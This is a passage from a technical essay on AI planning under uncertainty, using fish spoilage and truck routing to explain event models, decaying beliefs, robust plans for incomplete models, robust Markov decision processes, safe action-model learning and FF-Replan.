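The Bremen group simulated a variation of over 50 per cent in remaining quality. With an activation energy of 80 kJ/mol, that is plausible for a journey of several days but not for the drive to Frankfurt. If two pallets start with ten days of shelf life, one at 1 °C and the other at 6 °C, the warmer one has half as much left as the colder one after about 3.6 days. After 5.5 hours, the gap is less than five hours, or 2 per cent. On a short trip, a pallet's position in the container matters mainly when the fish is already near its limit. If both pallets start with eight hours of shelf life, the colder one arrives fresh and the warmer one spoils on the way.

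Tracking each pallet separately takes many sensors. Jedermann and colleagues considered it too expensive to send all the readings to a central server over a mobile or satellite link, so their supervision agent did the calculation inside the container. A warehouse could use the results to send out the goods that will expire first instead of those that arrived first.

### Events with a probability

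Unlike the events in the table, a traffic jam on the A7 doesn't follow inevitably from the processes, as far as the truck's agent can tell, so the model must give it a probability. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) describes two ways of putting such an event into a Markov decision process. In an implicit-event model, the outcome probabilities of each action already include whatever else might happen at the same time. The two-route example used this kind of model, with the 20 per cent chance of congestion included in the action of driving down the A7. An explicit-event model describes the drive and the jam separately and then combines them.

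The modeller has to supply the effects of each action and each event on its own, the probability of each event in every state, and a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is that the action comes first. If action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $u$ with probability $P_a(u \mid s)$, and an event then occurs with probability $q(u)$ and leads to $s'$ with probability $P_e(s' \mid u)$, the combined probability is

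$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_u P_a(u \mid s)\,\big[\,q(u)\,P_e(s' \mid u) + (1-q(u))\,\mathbf{1}(s'=u)\,\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}(s'=u)$ is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. The result is an implicit model, which standard solution methods can use.

The order in which the model applies the agent's action and an outside event can matter, though. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that tries to collect the mail in the same time step in which new mail arrives. If the mail comes first, the robot picks it up; otherwise it stays in the box. Suppose that a truck will reach the last free bay at Kassel in the next hour, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival will also arrive in that hour. The truck never loses the bay if the model applies the truck's action first, but loses it 10 per cent of the time if the model applies the rival's arrival first. If both trucks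 are equally likely to arrive at any moment of the hour, the correct chance of losing the bay is 5 per cent.

Sometimes actions can't be done one after another in any order and must happen at the same time. If a glass of water is standing on a table, lifting either side of the table alone spills the water, but if two people lift both sides together, the water stays in the glass.

An operator with good records may still prefer the implicit form, because the durations of past A7 trips already include the effect of jams. The explicit form is easier to correct. If roadworks raise the chance of congestion, the modeller changes one probability instead of revising every action that uses the road. A dispatcher can also check the list of events and notice that road closures are missing. In an implicit model, the dispatcher can't tell whether the modeller overlooked closures or judged them negligible.

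### Beliefs that lose value with age

Some processes continue while the agent isn't observing them, so its knowledge becomes steadily less reliable. *Temporal Reasoning About Uncertain Worlds* (Hanks, 1987) describes plans for a mobile supply robot with goals such as having 20 barrels of gasoline at a fuel depot by nine the next morning. The robot can't be certain that the drums are at the loading dock where it expects them. Travel time on a road depends on the truck's speed, the time of day and the weather. The robot can forecast the weather with varying precision, using different amounts of resources.

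An earlier program by Thomas Dean assumed that a fact stays true until something contradicts it, as a classical planner does. In Hanks's program, a belief can weaken with age. Each belief has two strengths between 0 and 1, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against, and the user chooses how fast each strength fades. In Hanks's example, evidence that a gun is loaded fades linearly to zero over a month. The program then has no evidence either way, which is different from a belief that the gun is probably unloaded.

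Not all beliefs should fade with time. In Hanks's model, evidence that someone is alive runs out after six months, but evidence that someone is dead keeps its full strength. Likewise, a record that the fish is fresh needs a date, because only spoilage is permanent. If evidence that the drums are at the dock fades steadily to nothing over 12 hours, a sighting at 6 p.m. still has three-quarters of its strength at 9 p.m. and none at 6 a.m., so the robot should check again before it leaves.

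The program recalculates a belief when relevant new evidence arrives, so a cancelled booking would weaken the expectation of a free bay without anyone having to query it. However, the only tests Hanks reports are two variants of a small puzzle about a shooting, not deliveries by the robot, and he calls many of the puzzle's assumptions arbitrary. How fast a belief should fade is a fact about the world that someone has to measure, like the activation energy of fish spoilage.

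### Moving between safe states

An agent can also plan around harmful events without knowing how likely they are. *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) considers events that may or may not occur whenever their conditions hold. Some of these events lead to a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. The paper calls a state safe if no sequence of events can turn it into a dead end while the agent does nothing, so an agent can wait in a safe state indefinitely.

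Most goals require the agent to pass through unsafe states, so the method searches for a robust plan from one safe state to the next, one that works whatever events occur on the way. While building the plan, the planner keeps a list of facts that events might have made true by then and another of facts they might have made false. The first list determines which further events are possible. The planner can add an action only if all its preconditions are certain to hold. In one example, an underwater vehicle must cross a ship's path. The vehicle crosses after five steps and the ship needs eight to get there, so the crossing is robust.

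If no robust plan reaches the final goal, the planner looks for an ordinary plan with at most one unsafe action in a row, then at most two, and so on up to a limit. The agent carries out as much of this plan as is certain to succeed and end in a safe state, then observes the world again. If the next part is too risky, it searches for a robust detour to the next safe state, and if there is none, it waits.

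Chrpa and colleagues tested this on six problems with the underwater vehicle and six based on a computer game in which platforms shrink and vanish under the player. They ran each problem 100 times, and their method reached the goal in all 1,200 runs. Two methods that ignored events while planning and replanned when something went wrong succeeded in 47 to 98 per cent of runs on each vehicle problem, but in no more than 24 per cent on any platform problem. An earlier method of theirs, which estimates how close a state is to a dead end, succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent. On average, the new method spent 0.4 to 7 seconds planning, depending on the problem. A planner that tries to prepare for every possible outcome solved only one of the twelve problems within the half-hour limit, taking 987 seconds.

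A perfect score is easier to reach in these problems because the safe states are close together and an expert lists them in advance. Chrpa and colleagues also describe a problem that their method cannot solve, with three shrinking platforms in a row. No robust plan crosses all three, so the agent stays where it is forever, although a more flexible policy could cross by stepping back when necessary. Getting stuck in a safe place is still much better for a submarine than being hit by a ship.

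Decay is a process that spoils the fish without any action by the agent, so under the strict definition no state is safe until the fish has been delivered. A cold store only slows the decay. A freight version of the method would need states that are safe for a limited time. For example, fish with 48 hours of shelf life, in a cold store three hours from Frankfurt, can wait up to 45 hours. Chrpa and colleagues plan to extend their approach to timelines, which might allow such states.

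### Processes that the agent can only request

A parcel cannot move itself, so its agent's model should contain the action "ask a carrier to drive to Kassel" instead of the STRIPS-style action "drive to Kassel". The only certain effect of asking is that a request is waiting for an answer.

PDDL+ is poorly suited to describing a carrier that can ignore a request, because its events must occur whenever their conditions hold. The model used by Chrpa and colleagues is closer, since it allows an event to fail to occur. But their robust plans consider only the harm that events might do and never rely on their help, so no plan that needs a carrier to move a parcel is robust by their standard.

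A process with a random delay fits a request better. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses such processes to plan for robots. Each process has conditions that start it, conditions that must stay true, an effect, a probability distribution for the delay, and a number for how reliably the effect follows. For the load attendant, a request and a free truck would start the process, the truck would have to stay free, and the effect would be that the pallet is on board. The agent can then choose to wait, and the planner skips ahead to the next change that matters.

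The fish keeps spoiling while the agent waits for a carrier to accept. Suppose each carrier has a 70 per cent chance of accepting within an hour, independently of the others, and the load attendant asks one carrier at a time. After three hours, the chance that a carrier has accepted is $1 - 0.3^3$, or about 97 per cent. In a cold store, those three hours use up three hours of shelf life, but if the fish has warmed to the 15 °C of an open dock, they use up about 16.5 hours. An agent that can only ask for transport should therefore ask while the fish is still cold, or ask several carriers at once and accept the risk of having to cancel one.

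### The cost of a richer model

Modeling processes and events can make planning, which is already hard, even harder. Fox and Long prove that no program can check every PDDL+ plan. They show how to encode any computer program as a set of events, so that a plan with a single action succeeds only if the program eventually stops, which no method can decide in all cases.

Checking a plan is practical if events don't set off long chains of other events and the curves that describe changing quantities are simple enough. Finding a plan is harder. Fox and Long identify restricted versions of PDDL+ in which a program can always determine whether a plan exists, but the one that allows quantities to change at different rates has to reset a quantity whenever its rate changes. That version can't represent a tank that starts to fill faster when someone opens a second tap, or a shipment of fish, whose shelf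 life must not return to its starting value each time the container warms up.

Practical planners often divide time into equal steps instead. In the example with the empty fuel tank, a model with one-hour steps puts the spoilage at five hours, which is 15 minutes too late. Steps of 15 minutes would reduce the error, but the planner would have to process four times as many steps.

Recent evidence suggests that planners for PDDL+ have become good. Micheli, Scala and Valentini (2026), in *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+*, translate problems with timed actions into PDDL+. An action with a fixed duration becomes an action that starts it, a process that measures the time and an event that ends it. They were surprised to find that PDDL+ planners were competitive with the best specialised planners on problems with many numerical quantities, and often better. But the original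 problems contain no continuous change, so the only processes in the translated versions are clocks that run at a constant speed. The result is therefore little evidence of how well these planners would handle a process whose rate changes, such as cooling.

A special-purpose program may be enough for a single important application. Fox and Long cite work by Mark Boddy and Daniel Johnson on an oil refinery, where a coarse model that reduced efficiency by 1 per cent could cost a quarter of a million dollars a day. Boddy and Johnson's program took a reasonable time to find the best solution to a problem with about 14,000 continuous variables and 40 yes-or-no decisions.

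Calibration may be the more serious difficulty for freight, since a precise formula with the wrong constants still gives wrong answers. Suppose fish with ten hours of shelf life at 1 °C spends the 5.5-hour drive at 6 °C. If the activation energy is 60 kJ/mol, the fish uses up 8.8 hours and arrives fresh, but it spoils at 80 kJ/mol, which uses up 10.3 hours, and at 100 kJ/mol, which uses up 12.1. If the activation energy is known to be 80 kJ/mol but the agent doesn't know whether the pallet is at 1 °C or 6 °C, the loss could be anywhere from 5.5 to 10.3 hours, a wider range. In this example, an operator would gain more from buying another temperature sensor than from funding a more exact study of how fish decays.

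Software could learn some of these processes from experience. The system by Liang and colleagues starts with one or two demonstrations and some basic skills, then practises. A language model proposes processes, and the system uses a statistical score to select among them. In one illustration, the robot's first plan spills water, and a revised model leads to a plan that works. The learned models led to better results than a range of other methods in five simulated tabletop environments. The spilled water was simulated, however, and learning about spoilage from real failures would ruin a load of fish each time, so an operator would have to rely on records of past trips, which contain few failures if the trips were well run.

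The model can also describe some activities in less detail than others. Fox and Long keep fixed-duration actions in PDDL+ for activities whose internal details don't affect the plan, such as cleaning a window. The drive from Bremerhaven to Bremen can be a one-hour action even if the decay of the fish is a process. A modeller could reserve processes for quantities that might cross a limit before the trip ends. If the fish has ten days of shelf life and the refrigeration works, a fixed allowance for decay during the drive is enough, but with only eight hours left, the same allowance would hide the failure that ruins the load.

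## Can the agent plan when it knows its model is incomplete?

Modellers often know where a model is weak but not how to correct it. For example, a dispatcher may have heard that a warehouse in Kassel accepts fish only with a health certificate, but be unable to reach anyone there to confirm it. In a master's thesis, Weber (2011) lists four ways an agent can handle such gaps: ignore them, plan around them, ask an expert, or learn by trial and error. Planning around a gap requires no expert and avoids the losses of trial and error, such as a spoiled load of fish, but the agent can do it only if its model describes the gap.

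### Possible preconditions and possible effects

Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, extend STRIPS-style models so that a modeller can record such doubts. An action can have possible preconditions, which it may turn out to need, and possible effects, which it may turn out to have. The modeller gives each of these a probability of being real, and the method uses 1/2 if the modeller gives none. With $K$ doubtful entries, there are $2^K$ ways to decide which ones are real, and each way produces a complete model, or completion. The robustness of a plan $\pi$ is the total probability of the completions $D_i$ in which it reaches the goal:

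$$R(\pi) = \sum_{i\,:\;\pi \text{ reaches the goal in } D_i} \Pr(D_i)$$

Nguyen and colleagues treat the doubtful entries as independent, so the probability of a completion is a product of the modeller's figures.

Suppose, with invented details, that the load attendant needs a cold store for the warm fish. The modeller thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Kassel requires a certificate that this fish lacks, so a plan to unload there has a robustness of 0.6. A plan to use a cold store in Paderborn has two doubtful steps. Docking may require a tail lift that the truck lacks, and storage may require barcodes that the pallets lack. The modeller puts the chance of each requirement at 10 per cent.

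| Tail lift required? | Barcodes required? | Probability | Does the Paderborn plan work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.81 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.09 | no |
| yes | no | 0.09 | no |
| yes | yes | 0.01 | no |

The Paderborn plan has a robustness of 0.81, so it is the better choice even though it has twice as many doubtful steps.

The ranking is only as reliable as the modeller's probability estimates. If the chance that Kassel requires a certificate is 10 per cent instead of 40, Kassel ranks first, with 0.9. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues with three doubtful entries, a plan works in six of the eight completions. Its robustness is 0.75 if all eight are equally likely, but 0.55 if the modeller is 90 per cent sure that one of the possible preconditions is real.

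### Retries and backups

A doubtful precondition differs from a random failure because retrying the action does not help. If each attempt to start a forklift has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, two attempts raise the chance to 51 per cent. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that the forklift is strong enough for the pallet, a second attempt leaves the chance of success at 30 per cent, because the forklift will either lift the pallet every time or never. To make a plan more robust, the agent has to add a step that can succeed when the first one fails.

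For example, the truck could try Kassel first and then go on to Paderborn. This plan fails only if both stores turn the fish away, so its robustness is

$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.19 = 0.924$$

The calculation relies on a rule that Nguyen and colleagues chose deliberately. If an action's preconditions don't hold, the state stays unchanged and the plan continues. They contrast this with a method by Weber and Daniel Bryce, in which a plan fails as soon as any step fails. Under that stricter rule, the combined plan has a robustness of zero, because either Kassel refuses the fish, or Kassel accepts it and nothing is left to store in Paderborn.

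Neither rule fits refrigerated freight very well. The trip can continue after a refusal in Kassel, but the refusal uses up time and shelf life, and the fish may reach Paderborn too late. The figure of 0.924 is therefore too high unless the fish has hours to spare.

### Turning doubts into hidden facts

To find a robust plan, Nguyen and colleagues translate the problem into conformant probabilistic planning. A conformant planner looks for a fixed sequence of actions that, without any observations, reaches the goal with at least a given probability. The translation adds a hidden fact for each doubtful entry, such as "Kassel requires a certificate". This fact is true from the start with probability 0.4, and no action can change it.

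Each action then gets one set of effects for every combination of its own hidden facts, so an action with $k$ doubtful entries gets $2^k$ sets. Unloading in Kassel, for example, moves the fish into the store if no certificate is required or the fish has one, and otherwise does nothing. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a plan reaches the goal with probability at least $\rho$ in the translated problem exactly when its robustness in the original is at least $\rho$. A planner can look for the most robust plan by raising $\rho$ step by step until no plan meets the threshold.

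Just calculating a plan's robustness can take a lot of computation. In a 2013 version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues show that the problem is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions and at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Twenty doubtful entries already produce more than a million completions.

### Robots that may be too weak

The main experiment is a freight problem. Each of two cities has an airport, a downtown area, a truck and three heavy containers, and two aeroplanes fly between the cities. The goal is to swap the cities' containers. Robots have to load them onto the trucks, and each city has one robot from each of $m$ manufacturers. All robots from one manufacturer share a design, which has a 70 per cent chance of being unable to load heavy containers. The model therefore has $2^m$ completions, and a plan that uses robots from $k$ manufacturers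 has a robustness of $1 - 0.7^k$.

The table gives the number of actions in the plans that the planner, Probabilistic-FF, found.

| Required robustness | $m=1$ | $m=2$ | $m=3$ | $m=4$ | $m=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 32 | 36 | 40 | 44 | 48 |
| 0.4 or 0.5 | no plan exists | 42 | 50 | 58 | 66 |
| 0.6 | no plan exists | no plan exists | 50 | 58 | 66 |
| 0.7 | no plan exists | no plan exists | no plan exists | 58 | 66 |
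| 0.8 | no plan exists | no plan exists | no plan exists | no plan exists | 66 |
| 0.9 | no plan exists | no plan exists | no plan exists | no plan exists | no plan exists |

With five manufacturers, raising the required robustness from 0.3 to 0.4 lengthens the plan from 48 actions to 66 and the planning time from about four minutes to about nine. Much of this increase comes from the planner rather than from the stricter requirement. Two manufacturers are enough for a robustness of 0.4, since $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. (Nguyen and colleagues write that three are enough, which is true, but their formula requires only two.) The 42-action plan for two manufacturers would work just as well in the problem with five. Probabilistic-FF used robots from all five because it ignores action costs, and because the simplified problem it uses to guide its search is probably too crude.

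Adding manufacturers makes the model more uncertain, but it also allows more robust plans because the agent has more backups. In practice, a backup helps only if it would fail for different reasons from the original. For example, ten spare robots with the same weak arm would leave the robustness at 0.3.

The planner did worse where backups were rare. When Nguyen and colleagues added doubtful entries at random to four standard test problems, it had few opportunities to improve its plans and struggled to reach the required robustness in the time available. In a problem with two satellites and five doubtful effects, it found no plan with a robustness of 0.7 within 15 minutes, although one existed.

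A later planner, PISA, works directly on the incomplete model instead of translating it. *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models* (Nguyen and Kambhampati, 2014) derives lower and upper bounds on a plan's robustness and uses them to guide a partly random search, which avoids much of the exact counting. The journal version, *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017), concludes that the translation appears to work only for small problems and that PISA handles much larger ones. In most of the test problems, PISA also found better plans than a leading planner for incomplete models, and found them faster.

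All of these planners produce fixed sequences, so the agent carries out every backup whether or not it needs it. A dispatcher would send one robot downtown, watch it try to lift a container, and send another only if it failed. Safra and Tennenholtz, in *On Planning while Learning*, study agents that observe results as they act. Their agent has a list of possible behaviours of the environment, one of which is real, and needs a plan that reaches the goal under all of them. In one example, the agent has a map but doesn't know where some one-way roads lead. Sometimes the only action that works under one behaviour leads to a dead end under another. The agent can still succeed if a test action gives different results under the two behaviours and another action undoes the test. Safra and Tennenholtz show that a program can check such a plan in reasonable time when the list is short, but finding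 one is apparently intractable even for simple systems.

### Planning for the worst probability

Possible preconditions suit rules that either exist or don't. With congestion on the A7, the agent knows that it can happen but isn't sure how often. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Garud Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, from the same year, handle this with robust Markov decision processes. In place of one probability distribution for each state and action, the model has a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of distributions that the agent considers possible. The agent maximizes the reward it can expect under the least favourable of them:

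$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V(s') \right]$$

This is the Bellman equation with one change, the minimum over $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. One can think of it as a game in which an opponent chooses the probabilities after seeing the agent's action. Nilim and El Ghaoui state in a shorter conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, that the agent's guaranteed result would be the same if the opponent had to choose first.

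The set should depend on how much data the agent has. Nilim and El Ghaoui recommend including every distribution under which the observed data would be reasonably likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the A7 was congested on 5 of the last 50 trips. The best estimate of the probability of congestion is 10 per cent, and a set built this way at the 95 per cent level runs from about 4 to 20 per cent. The worst case is above the break-even point of one in six, so a robust agent takes the A1. With 50 congested trips out of 500, the estimate is still 10 per cent, but the set shrinks to about 8 to 13 per cent. The worst case is then below the break-even point, so the agent takes the A7. An agent using an ordinary Markov decision process would take the A7 in both cases, because it plans with only the best estimate.

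If the true probability of congestion is 10 per cent, the robust agent in the first case loses an average of 12 minutes per trip by avoiding the A7. An agent loses much less time to its uncertainty if it can wait for the traffic report in Bremen before it chooses a road. Its expected trip time is $5 + 0.5q$ hours, where $q$ is the probability of congestion. That time varies by less than five minutes between $q = 0.04$ and $q = 0.2$.

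In *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong apply the method to routing aircraft around storms. Forecasts at the time detected only 28 per cent of storms, and 75 per cent of their warnings were false alarms. Planners usually treated a forecast storm zone as closed, which on 19 May 2001 left a huge area of airspace empty in what turned out to be good weather. The proposed method keeps such zones available and assumes that the pilot will know for certain, 15 minutes before reaching a zone, whether it contains a storm. Nilim and colleagues report that this flexibility reduces delay significantly when the storm probabilities are known. But small errors in the probabilities change the best route considerably, so they add the worst-case calculation.

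### When caution goes too far

In the robust Bellman equation, the opponent chooses the worst case for each state and action separately, so all of them can be as bad as possible at once. Suppose a parcel passes through ten depots, each with an estimated 2 per cent chance of losing it, and the agent considers anything from 1 to 5 per cent possible at each. The estimates imply an 18 per cent chance of losing the parcel somewhere. A robust agent plans for 40 per cent, which is correct only if all ten estimates are too low by the maximum amount. It might pay for an expensive direct courier to avoid a risk that is almost certainly smaller than it assumes.

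A set is called rectangular if its probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) collects results on such sets from several papers and explains that an agent can compute the best policy efficiently with rectangular sets, while general sets lose many of the convenient properties of ordinary Markov decision processes. One compromise is a family of sets known as "lightning does not strike twice", which limits how many states can be at their worst at the same time and would suit the ten depots.

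A weaker kind of rectangularity lets the agent link the actions available in one state, which can change the form of the best policy. Suppose the last free bay in Kassel is in one of two cold stores, the truck has time to reach only one, and nothing indicates which store has the bay. If the agent picks one, the fish spoils in the worst case. If it tosses a coin, the fish has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the free bay, wherever it is. But if the set treats the two stores as unrelated, the opponent can make both full, and the coin guarantees nothing. Tossing a coin is a sound policy in this example, although Grand-Clément notes that randomized decisions can be hard to explain to practitioners.

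Nilim and El Ghaoui claim that their kind of uncertainty set adds almost nothing to the computing time, but this isn't true of every set. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) says that even one evaluation of the robust Bellman equation can be too slow for practical use. Researchers were still working on faster methods in 2026 (*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*).

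The worst case is also a poor guide when it is the same for every plan. In the robot problem, there is always a completion in which no robot can lift a heavy container. A planner that considers only the worst completion rates every plan as a failure, so it cannot rank five manufacturers above one. Plan robustness distinguishes between them, but it needs a probability for each doubtful entry, and the modeller may have no basis for estimating one. The worst case is more useful to an operator with good records and a hard limit on losses, but for a doubtful rule at a new warehouse, even a rough probability is probably more helpful.

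### Gaps that nobody marked

Both methods require someone to indicate where the model may be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues assume that an action neither depends on nor changes any fact that the modeller hasn't listed for it as certain or possible. If the Kassel warehouse requires a booking and nobody has marked that as a possibility, the requirement is missing from all $2^K$ completions, so a plan can have a robustness of 1 and still fail. Similarly, the worst-case guarantee of a robust Markov decision process holds only if the true probabilities lie inside the set, and no distribution in the set includes a state that the modeller left out.

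Nguyen and colleagues mention that a modeller could reverse the default and treat every fact as possibly relevant to every action unless someone has ruled it out. With four actions and 30 facts, each fact could be a possible precondition of each action, or something that the action makes true or false, which gives up to 360 doubtful entries and about $10^{108}$ completions. The method would still cover only facts already in the model, so it would leave out the age of the fish if the model had no variable for it.

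### Learning only from what has worked

Records of past trips can reveal conditions that no modeller thought to mark. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) start with only a list of state variables and records of successful trips, with no description of the actions. Each record gives the full state before and after every action. Their agent cannot experiment, because the method is meant for tasks in which a single failure is unacceptable.

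For each action, the agent assumes the strictest preconditions that fit the records: everything that was true every time someone took the action. As effects, it takes every change that the records show. In symbols, if $\mathcal{T}(a)$ contains the recorded uses of action $a$, each with a state $s$ before it and a state $s'$ after it, the learned preconditions and effects are

$$\text{pre}(a) = \bigcap_{(s,\,s') \in \mathcal{T}(a)} s \qquad\qquad \text{eff}(a) = \bigcup_{(s,\,s') \in \mathcal{T}(a)} (s' \setminus s)$$

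An ordinary classical planner can then use this model.

Stern and Juba illustrate the method with one truck, one package and three places, A, B and C. In the first record, the truck drives from A to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads. From this record alone, the agent will drive from A to B only when the package is at B, because the package was there the one time it saw that drive. A second record shows that the package's location doesn't matter, so the agent drops the condition.

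Every plan that works in the learned model also works in reality. The learned preconditions include all the real ones, because a real precondition must have held every time the action succeeded. The records can miss an effect, but this doesn't make a plan fail. Suppose loading switches on the container's door alarm, but the alarm was already on before every recorded loading. The learned effects don't include the alarm because it never changed. But "alarm on" becomes a learned precondition, so the agent loads only when the alarm is already on, and then the missing effect changes nothing.

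This also covers the unmarked booking rule. If the records show that every truck that unloaded in Kassel had a booking, the agent will require one although nobody told it to. It will also require anything else the records show those trucks had in common, such as arriving on a weekday. The agent may therefore find no plan when a workable one exists.

More records make this less likely. Let $|A|$ be the number of actions, $|X|$ the number of variables and $d$ the largest number of values a variable can take. Stern and Juba prove that

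$$m \ge \frac{2 \ln d \; |A|}{\epsilon} \left( |X| + \log_2 \frac{2|A|}{\delta} \right)$$

records are enough for the agent to solve all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of new tasks, with probability $1 - \delta$, as long as the new tasks come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Their truck example has two variables, at most four values for each, and 12 actions (six drives, three pickups and three unloadings). With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 3,600 successful trips, for a world that has only 12 states. It has to hold for every possible distribution of tasks, so an actual agent would probably need far fewer. The formula is more useful for showing how the requirement grows. Each additional variable adds about 330 trips here, instead of doubling the total.

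The safety guarantee holds only in a deterministic, fully observable and static world, like the one classical planners assume, so it doesn't cover decaying fish or traffic jams. It also requires a complete list of variables. For example, if every recorded load of fish was less than four days old but age isn't among the variables, the learned model allows a trip with nine-day-old fish, and the guarantee fails without warning.

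The agent also can't learn about actions nobody has tried. If no truck in the records has used the cold store near Kassel, the learned model contains no action for unloading there, and the agent in the Bremen demonstration would have had nowhere to send the fish. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) eases this problem with a method that learns one general description of an action, such as unloading, instead of a separate one for each place. The agent can then use records from Hannover in Kassel if the two warehouses work the same way.

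An agent can also learn from failures. Weber's agent, Goalie, carries out plans and uses its observations to work out why actions failed, an approach Stern and Juba rule out. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) uses both failed and successful attempts to produce two models. Plans in the cautious model are sure to work, while the optimistic model contains a plan whenever one exists. If even the optimistic model has no plan for getting the fish to Frankfurt, the agent can stop searching. If only the optimistic model has one, the agent knows that success depends on something the records don't settle, and a dispatcher can decide whether to try the plan.

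Records of past plans can also help an agent work out where its model may be incomplete. In the journal version, Nguyen and colleagues describe an extension of PISA that uses successful past plans to make new plans more robust and reduce the modeller's work. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) starts with an incomplete model and examples of what human users did, searches for a set of candidate models that could explain them, and then looks for the plan most likely to succeed across that set. The method was tested on standard planning problems and a simulated robot, using complete models with some features removed. If experienced drivers keep making a phone call before they set off for Kassel, such a method could infer that the call matters, but it could not do this for a warehouse that opened last week, because it would have few or no examples to learn from.

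## When is it enough to watch and replan?

A warehouse that opened last week has no records to learn from, and nobody may have listed its rules as uncertain. The agent can still start with the model it has and correct the plan as it goes. It plans from the current state, takes the first action and compares the result with the model's prediction. It continues with the plan if they match, and otherwise makes a new plan from the state it has just observed.

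The agent doesn't have to compare every fact. It can work backwards from the goal to find the ones that the rest of the plan depends on. If $G$ is the set of facts that must hold after action $a$, and $a$ makes none of them false, then the facts that must hold before it are

$$(G \setminus \text{add}(a)) \cup \text{pre}(a)$$

where $\text{pre}(a)$ contains the preconditions of $a$. Suppose the fish is on the truck in Bremerhaven, and the remaining plan is to drive to Frankfurt and unload. Before unloading, the truck must be in Frankfurt with the fish inside. Before the drive, it must be in Bremerhaven with the fish inside, and a road must connect the two cities. If another truck breaks down in Osnabrück, the agent can ignore the news. If the road closes, it needs a new plan.

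This check shows whether the plan still works, but not whether it is still the best one. If a jam on the A7 clears while the truck is heading for the A1, no condition of the plan fails, so the agent notices the faster road only if it also recalculates travel times. It should probably require a minimum time saving before it switches, or small changes in the traffic reports could send the truck back and forth.

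Watching helps only if the agent can see what has changed. In *Investigations on Object-Centered Routing in Dynamic Environments*, Wenning, Görg and colleagues simulated trucks that chose their own routes while carrying goods between 18 German cities. When traffic flowed freely, 20 trucks were enough. They then added random jams on the road between Hannover and Kassel, with a probability of 0.2 and an average delay of 1.5 hours. When the trucks had no information about the jams, some cities got too few visits and undelivered goods piled up without limit, so the fleet had to grow to 23. With that information, 20 trucks were enough again.

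The jams added only 18 minutes to the average trip on that one road, but not seeing them raised the number of trucks needed by 15 per cent. Wenning and colleagues call these results initial, and the exact figure may depend on the setup. All three extra trucks started from Hamburg, and fewer might have been enough if they had started from a better location.

### Planning as if nothing could go wrong

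An agent that expects to replan can simplify its planning by ignoring uncertainty. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that does this. It rewrites the problem so that every action has only one result, then passes it to FF, a fast classical planner. The program follows FF's plan until it reaches a state the plan doesn't include, then calls FF again from that state.

There are two versions. The single-outcome version keeps only the most likely result of each action, so if the A7 has a 20 per cent chance of congestion, it plans as if the road were always clear. The all-outcomes version turns each possible result into a separate action. FF can then choose between "take the A7 and find it clear" and "take the A7 and get stuck", as if the driver controlled the traffic, but this also lets it find plans that depend on an unlikely result. In one test problem, each journey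 ends only when a step with a very small chance of success works. The all-outcomes version keeps trying and always reaches the goal, while the single-outcome version finds no plan.

The single-outcome version of FF-Replan won the first international competition for planning with probabilities in 2004, although most of the other entries used methods based on Markov decision processes. Five of the problems were deliveries in which a vehicle sometimes ends up in the wrong city. Each program had up to 30 attempts at each problem, and FF-Replan succeeded in all 150 attempts at these five. Among its competitors that had neither human hints nor training, only one solved any of the five, and it solved just one. A vehicle that ends up in the wrong city only has to make an extra drive, so the program can ignore the possibility until it happens.

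Yoon and colleagues also ran the all-outcomes version on the 135 problems from the 2006 competition, which it had not officially entered. Averaged over the nine types of problem, it reached the goal in 77 per cent of attempts, compared with 54 per cent for the official winner. But its plans could be wasteful. In a block-stacking problem, it averaged 73 actions when it succeeded, while a competitor that succeeded every time used 37.

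The results reflect the problems as much as the program. Yoon and colleagues themselves attribute FF-Replan's success to competition problems that mostly didn't test the full difficulty of planning with probabilities. In many of the 2006 problems about flat tyres, the choice of route hardly mattered. Where it did matter, FF-Replan seems to have been lucky.

### Dead ends

Two problems from 2004 come close to a controlled experiment. In both, a car can take a route with spare tyres at some stops or a route without any. In one problem, the driver can call a breakdown service after a flat tyre, at a cost. In the other, a flat tyre with no spare is a dead end. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in all 30 attempts with the breakdown service, but in only 7 of 30 without it. Another program succeeded in all 30 attempts without the service.

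The reason is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose a truck can reach Frankfurt by a short route of three legs or a long one of five. Each leg takes an hour and has a 20 per cent chance of a flat tyre. The truck carries no spare, and on the short route nobody can supply one, so the chance of arriving is

$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

On the five-leg long route, a garage at each stop can repair the truck in an hour, so the truck always arrives, taking six hours on average. Both versions of FF-Replan take the three-leg short route instead, because they plan for a trip without flat tyres. The truck gets stuck on that route nearly half the time. FF-Replan detects this at once and tries to replan, but no workable plan exists.

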